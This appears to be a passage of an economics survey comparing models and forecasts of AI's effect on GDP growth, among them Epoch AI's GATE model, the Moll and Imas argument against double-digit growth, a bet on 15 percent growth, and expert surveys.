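In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults to see which scenario the public's expectations resemble. Respondents estimated when AI would match professionals at eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also said how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long someone it displaced would need to find a new job. None of the questions were about GDP, and the researchers did not use the answers to set the scenarios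 or give them probabilities.

Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into numbers and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had given all five answers it needs for 2030. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above that path.

The match depends on which survey question is used. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the conversion treats as 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers were asked about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. Using that figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of all human tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

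### GATE: from computing to output

Korinek and colleagues assume a path for AI progress, whereas in *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, progress depends on how much the economy spends on AI. *GATE* has three linked parts.

The first turns money into computing. Each year the economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and software research. Effective compute is the number of operations the chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only chips made afterwards. Expanding very quickly costs extra because suppliers cannot keep up.

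The second part describes how computing leads to automation. Once the effective compute used to train the largest AI system passes a threshold, every tenfold increase adds the same number of tasks AI can do, until it can do them all. If the threshold were a hundred-thousandth of what full automation requires, for example, each tenfold increase would automate a fifth of the tasks not yet automated at the start. To a limited extent, users can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI work longer on each problem. A hundred times as much computing during use might replace a tenfold increase in training. The rest of the computing runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI has learned.

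The third part turns work into output:

$$Y = A\,T^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}.$$

$T$ combines all tasks, whether people or AI do them, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. $K$ is ordinary capital, and $F$ is a fixed input such as land, which earns a share $\mu$ of income. Higher output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. As AI takes over more tasks, labour becomes an input the economy can build more of, and the model approaches the AK model.

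Potlogea and Ho reported that growth in GATE passes 20 percent a year when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is comparable, with growth of 15 percent when AI has a part in 30 percent of human work. Growth is fast in both models because automation is advancing rapidly at that point, and it would soon slow if automation stopped at 30 percent.

#### An investment forecast that missed

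GATE's investment results are the best reason for caution. In the default simulation, the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or about a quarter of its output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, whose $500 billion commitment was among the largest at the time.

The figure is so high because the model has a single planner who knows that full automation is coming and makes every investment decision in the interest of the average household. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so even enormous spending is worthwhile if it brings full automation somewhat sooner. Actual investors do not know whether AI will get that far, and they would have to share the benefits with competitors and customers.

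Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One lowers the apparent return on research by a factor of ten, and the other adds a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Together they reduce investment in 2025 to 15 percent of world output, which is still many times too high. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight, since the model overestimates investment even with the cautious settings. Investment drives automation in GATE, so this overestimate also makes the model's early growth rates too high.

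#### What GATE leaves out

Some omissions make growth in GATE too slow. TFP outside AI is constant, so without AI, output per person would eventually stop growing, as in Solow's model with fixed technology. AI also cannot speed up general research. Epoch AI left these effects out partly because they often lead to infinite output, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. Software progress cannot explode on its own, because the economy pays for software research out of output and the model does not represent AI researchers separately.

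Other omissions make the model's growth too fast. The model treats physical and cognitive tasks alike, so AI can learn plumbing with more computing alone, without robots. It leaves out shortages of training data and the time firms need to adopt new technology. It also assumes extra chips always help, although delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ operations.

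These errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. GATE is more useful for seeing how investment and automation reinforce each other than for predicting when a boom will happen.

### Which differences matter most

The table sets these models beside two from earlier sections.

| Model | Main data | Growth without AI | Task elasticity | Research | Horizon | Result |
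|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Task ratings, two trials of AI assistants | Not specified | Not needed | Left out | 10 years | TFP growth up 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ability ratings, three trials, falling computing costs | Not specified | Not needed | Left out | 10 years | TFP growth up 0.68 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues | US job surveys, AI use, assumptions for 2030 | GDP grows 2% | 0.5 | Rises with GDP, cannot improve AI | 2030 | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher |
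| *GATE* | Computing trends, expert opinion | No TFP growth | 0.61 | Chips and AI software only | Open-ended | World growth above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | US productivity since 1950 | 2% per person | 0.3 | Improves people and machines | 2060 and beyond | Income 13% higher in 2060 if past patterns continue |
| Davidson and colleagues | Returns to research in software, chips and the US economy | Depends on population | 1, lower in an extension | AI automates all kinds | No fixed date | Growth explodes if AI does 13% of tasks in every sector |

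The results depend most on how much work AI takes over and how much better it does that work. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the product of AI's reach, use and gain per task is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and so is the GDP gain. No choice of production function could reconcile Acemoglu's assumptions with those of the extreme scenario. His inputs imply that AI will be worth using for tasks that make up less than 5 percent of GDP after ten years, while in the extreme scenario it does work worth 18 percent of GDP after less than four.

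The next most important difference is whether economic growth improves AI. In the first three models in the table, AI progress is an input, so growth returns to normal once AI has spread. In GATE and the model of Davidson and colleagues, output funds more computing or research, which leads to more automation. This feedback matters more over longer horizons. Adjusting the inputs can substitute for it in a forecast for 2030, but not in one for 2060.

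The elasticity of substitution between tasks makes little difference by 2030, although it was important in the debate over weak links. Under the extreme scenario's other assumptions, if workers could change jobs without delay, GDP in 2030 would be about 42 percent above the no-AI path with an elasticity of 0.3 and about 44 percent above it with an elasticity of 0.61. The difference is small because most tasks still need people at that point, and AI has made the others cheaper but not free.

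The elasticity becomes decisive for output later. Suppose AI eventually did all cognitive work at no cost, displaced workers moved to physical jobs, and capital remained available at today's return. Output would then be 4 times what it would be without AI at an elasticity of 0.3, 7 times at 0.5 and 12 times at 0.61.

As in the previous section's examples, the baseline growth rate matters mainly when AI's effect is small. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 percent changes a forecast seven times as much as AI's entire effect in Acemoglu's estimate.

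## From AI capability to measured GDP

Most of the models so far go straight from what AI can do to what the economy produces. In practice, a firm has to adopt the AI, reorganize its work and sell the extra output, and statisticians then have to count that output. Each step can delay growth or distort the figures.

| Step | How it can delay growth | How it can distort the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI | Cautious or heavily regulated firms wait | Staff finish sooner, but nobody records the time saved |
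| Firms reorganise | Training and redesign take people away from production | Accounts record the cost but not the better organisation |
| Investors supply capital | Power stations, data centres and robots take years to build | Construction raises GDP before anyone benefits from the AI |
| Customers buy the output | People want only so much of what AI makes cheap | Falling prices shrink an industry's weight in GDP |
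| Statisticians value it | – | Free services count for little, and quality is hard to price |

Only about 10 percent of American firms used AI regularly in late 2025, according to a Morgan Stanley note quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The pause before the gale*. Even regular use may not raise output. If an employee writes a report in two hours instead of four, the firm produces no more than before until it finds something else for her to do.

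### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm can lower its measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's processes around AI, so output falls to 90 units a year. In the third year they return to production, and every worker produces 15 percent more than before, which raises output to 115 units.

| Year | Measured output | Change | Output including the redesign work |
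|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | −10% | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 0% | 100 |
| 3 | 115 | +28% | 115 |

The redesign is an investment, like a new building, but standard accounts treat it as an ordinary expense, so they show too little growth at first and too much later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips and then rises. Even the 15 percent overstates technological progress, because part of it is the return on two years of redesign work.

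*Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026, Economic Innovation Group) draws on Syverson's earlier work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. They found that, for earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of 10 percent or more. Slow measured growth therefore does not prove that AI has no effect.

The J-curve could hide a modest boom, but hardly an explosive one. Unmeasured investment holds down measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. Hiding 1 percentage point of growth a year for five years would require this investment to rise by about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.5 trillion a year. Hiding 10 points a year over the same period would require it to reach more than a third of total output, measured and unmeasured.

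### Free services and falling prices

GDP values most things at the price people pay. If someone stops paying a lawyer $200 for a letter and gets one from a free chatbot instead, GDP initially falls by $200, although the customer still gets a letter. GDP recovers only when the lawyer finds other work.

Products that improve quickly are also hard to measure, because statisticians must decide how much of a change in spending reflects better quality. Research described in the newsletter Import AI found that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster than spending, at more than 200 percent a year, and output adjusted for better software grew faster still.

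The 2025 spending was about 0.7 percent of GDP. If statisticians understated the growth of a sector of that size by 100 percentage points, they would understate GDP growth by about 0.7 points. The error would be smaller for imported chips, because correcting the investment figure would also raise the imports that statisticians subtract when calculating GDP.

Falling prices have a different effect. As with the cost disease, they can shrink the weight of the fastest-growing part of the economy. Suppose an AI service starts with 10 percent of spending and doubles its productivity every year, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the service and everything else, its contribution to growth soon fades:

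| Year | Relative price | Share of spending | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.9% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.2 |

After a decade the service is a thousand times more productive, but it has raised total output by only 23 percent. That small figure is accurate, because people gain less from each further improvement in something they already have in abundance. With an elasticity of 2, the service would take 78 percent of spending by year 5, and the economy would be growing more than 50 percent a year.

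Agriculture followed the first pattern. It employed 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*.

### What American growth figures show

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The economy grew about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself, which would compound to 4.3 percent if it continued for a full year. Output per person rose only 1.8 percent over the year to that quarter, according to FRED data.

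Productivity growth was also ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, and that this growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

#### Building data centres

Axios attributes the upward revision to GDP partly to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses the centre productively. Such spending adds to GDP growth only while it is rising, so constant spending of $219 billion a year would add nothing to growth.

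Computing spending rose by $129 billion in 2025, or about 0.4 percent of GDP before subtracting imported chips. Morgan Stanley expected AI investment to add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to growth in 2026 and 2027, including some productivity benefits.

Without data centres, growth would have been lower by less than their full contribution, because many of the electricians, engineers and investors behind the boom would have found other projects. Yglesias (2026) objects to subtracting the full contribution because a dynamic economy adjusts in this way.

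#### Gaining productivity from AI

Syverson looks at American labour productivity for gains from using AI. Productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022. If the faster pace lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up about 7 percent higher than at the slower pace. That would be a substantial gain, but smaller than the one from the boom of 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew almost 3 percent a year.

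AI alone probably did not start the acceleration, because AI investment was still small in 2022. People were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often after the pandemic. AI could be contributing now.

Syverson also finds that industries with wider AI adoption by 2025 tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail had a large productivity gain despite little use of AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, although Syverson warns against dropping an observation because it is inconvenient.

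Luck, who found no such link up to 2024 in an analysis for CSIS, also compares the present with the internet boom. Output growth rose from about 3 percent a year to about 5 percent in the late 1990s. Since 2022 it has barely changed, and hours worked have grown more slowly. The comparison is less convincing for AI than for personal computers, because a technology that replaces workers could raise productivity by reducing hours. But then the reduction should have been largest in the industries most exposed to AI, and it was not.

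Profits show little sign of a boom either. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no effect of AI on profit margins outside the technology industry. In October Slok still saw no effect on productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Margins are a poor test by themselves, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. The productivity figures are stronger evidence, and they do not yet show a boom that AI clearly caused.

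### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively and that this can lead to explosive output in a standard growth model. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast.

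One recommended approach is to think first about how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time requires average growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. Growth would probably rise gradually, so the later rates would have to be higher than these averages. If growth started at 2 percent and rose steadily, it would have to reach about 7.5 percent by the fifteenth year for income to double, and about 33 percent for income to rise tenfold.

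According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

#### Fast, economy-wide automation

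The history of electricity and computers gives good reason to doubt that automation will be fast. But Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that automation can raise output greatly without covering the whole economy, if it happens quickly.

The speed of automation matters more for growth than whether AI can automate every task. Suppose tasks worth 30 percent of costs became free, the displaced workers and equipment moved to other tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5. Output would double. Doubling over five years would add about 15 percentage points to annual growth, while doubling over 15 years would add about 5 points, which is close to what Moll and Imas suggest.

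#### Continued spending on automated goods

As automated products get cheaper, people may spend more on things that still need human work or scarce materials. In a talk summarised by Princeton, the economist Luis Garicano expects most careers to remain in "messy" jobs that combine thinking with physical and social tasks. In other jobs, customers want a human to do the work. Silicon Continent describes an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people paid extra for a good that others could not have, but the premium fell by half when a machine had made the good.

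These weak links limit how far output can rise, but the limit could be high. If 80 percent of the economy by cost became free and everyone displaced moved to the rest, output could rise tenfold even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Spread over 15 years, that would be growth of 16.6 percent a year. Growth could therefore reach double digits even as spending shifted towards human work. This would require robots and reorganisation on a huge scale within those 15 years, and the main reason to doubt it is that these changes may take longer.

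#### Buyers and investment

Layoffs could reduce spending before new jobs appear. In a widely read scenario from Citrini, AI eliminates office jobs and profits without creating enough new demand, so by June 2028 unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the stock market has fallen 38 percent. In *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Citrini greatly underestimates the stimulus from cheap production and wrongly assumes that the government would do nothing.

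The reply is strong for the long run. Every sale gives someone income, and if the owners of AI save most of theirs, the savings can pay for more machines. The reply is weaker for a sudden transition, when firms may not invest because their customers are losing jobs.

Current investment plans do not imply double-digit growth either. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model based on AI firms' spending. Outside the model's extreme scenarios, the AI sector grows from about 3 to 8 percent of GDP and adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, which adds a little over 1 percentage point to annual growth.

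#### Cyber incidents

This assumption seems unnecessarily strict. If an attack destroyed 5 percent of the capital stock and capital's share of income was one-third, output would fall by about 1.7 percent. An economy growing 10 percent a year would recover that in two months. Attacks would do more damage if they repeatedly disabled essential services, such as electricity, or led governments to restrict AI.

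#### Automated research

Research may speed up more in some fields than in others. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) explains that AI can test software thousands of times entirely on a computer, whereas new drugs and chips need physical tests.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that a technology used only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but that larger gains would probably come from using AI throughout the economy. The AK model also produces growth above 30 percent without new ideas if machines are cheap enough, so explosive research is only one way to reach double-digit growth.

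Moll and Imas make a good case that growth above 10 percent is unlikely soon, but their list of five assumptions makes it look harder to achieve than it is. If all five were necessary and independent, and each had a 60 percent chance of holding, the chance of such growth would be only 8 percent. But some are unnecessary, and others are likely to hold or fail together.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

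Moll has bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) says the fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and only humans are included in the population.

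The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen initially bet $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Imas later joined Moll's side, and Albanie, his colleague at Google DeepMind, raised his stake. Noahpinion's *Roundup #88* reports that the total reached $425,000 by September.

At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. But money would matter less to someone in an economy growing 15 percent a year, so a person who bets on fast growth for profit should want a chance above 20 percent. The break-even chance therefore doesn't exactly measure what the bettors believe.

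The bet also concerns a more extreme claim than the essay does. If income per person grew 12 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would more than double and the essay's argument would have failed, but Moll would still win the bet.

### What economists and AI insiders expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked economists, AI experts, "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, 27 of the 52 AI experts came from industry and 25 from policy.

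Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days.

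| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Median growth forecast | Median if progress is rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 4% or less |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 2.5% | 4% or less |

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports median growth forecasts for 2030 under the rapid scenario of 3.3 percent among economists and 3.7 percent among AI experts. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance. Even assuming it happened, their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent, which excludes double-digit growth.

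Most of the disagreement was about AI's economic effects, not its capabilities. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Economists who expected little change mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

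Their rapid-scenario forecast of 3.5 percent growth in 2050 is hard to reconcile with the growth models. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. Machines that only match the cost of human workers need not produce a boom, as the AK model's base case showed, but machine costs would fall more than 200-fold between 2030 and 2050 if they halved every two and a half years. Growth of 3.5 percent would then require very slow adoption or severe weak links.

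Predictions from AI companies and their circle are much higher:

| Forecast | Growth per year | Economy of 100 after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent in every surveyed group | 2.5% | 128 |
| Elon Musk, for 2027 | About 4% | 148 |
| Moll and Imas's suggested baseline | 4–5% | 148–163 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 259–405 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of *Situational Awareness* | 30% | 1,379 |

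The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports Musk's guess, and Moll and Imas quote the last two forecasts. They also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but three doublings in the decade would need growth of only 23 percent a year.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders generalise from their own surroundings, where change is unusually fast. Economists could be making the opposite mistake by generalising from a century without machines able to replace workers.

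Debate has done little to narrow the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. After they exchanged arguments, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median expert's stayed at 25 percent. In a later study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the opposing side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either. The article concludes that the arguments are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs, which makes new data especially valuable.

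### Observations that would separate the models

The larger a boom is, the sooner it will be detectable in GDP. Annual growth in GDP per person has varied by about 2.2 percentage points around its average since 1947. If each year's variation is independent of the others, a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 4.5 percent would be distinguishable from normal variation after about three years, whereas a lasting rise of 0.7 points would take about 40 years. More detailed figures could distinguish the models sooner.

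| Observation | If machines can replace most workers | If weak links dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income outside technology firms | Keeps rising | Stays stable, or falls as automated output gets cheap |
| Time for an AI worker or robot to pay for itself | Falls below about a year, including in physical work | Falls quickly only in office work |
| Productivity in health care, construction and retail | Accelerates after AI-building industries | Stays near its old rate |
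| Prices of care, repairs and teaching | Fall relative to wages | Rise roughly with wages |
| Output growth | Rises for years as machines multiply | Rises modestly, then fades unless automation continues |

A rising capital share would be ambiguous evidence of automation by itself, because the share can also rise when firms with little competition increase their profits. The evidence would be stronger if the share rose in many industries while prices fell and output grew. Productivity in industries that use AI but do not build it is probably the most useful early indicator, because data-centre spending cannot directly inflate it.

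Research progress has to be measured separately. Output per human researcher should rise in almost any model in which AI helps with research, so a rise in it doesn't show whether progress will sustain itself. A better test compares research output with all the inputs, including staff, AI systems and computing for experiments. If progress accelerates while staff and computing grow no faster than before, the returns to research may be high enough for an intelligence explosion. If progress accelerates only when companies buy more chips, computing is still a bottleneck.

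Measures of technological progress should also be hard to inflate. AI can multiply papers and patents without producing many more useful discoveries, so better measures include effective new drugs, crop yields and the cost of batteries. If only software improved faster, that could reflect either an intelligence explosion or a narrow boom. Faster progress in fields that depend on physical experiments would be much stronger evidence that AI was raising technological growth across the economy.
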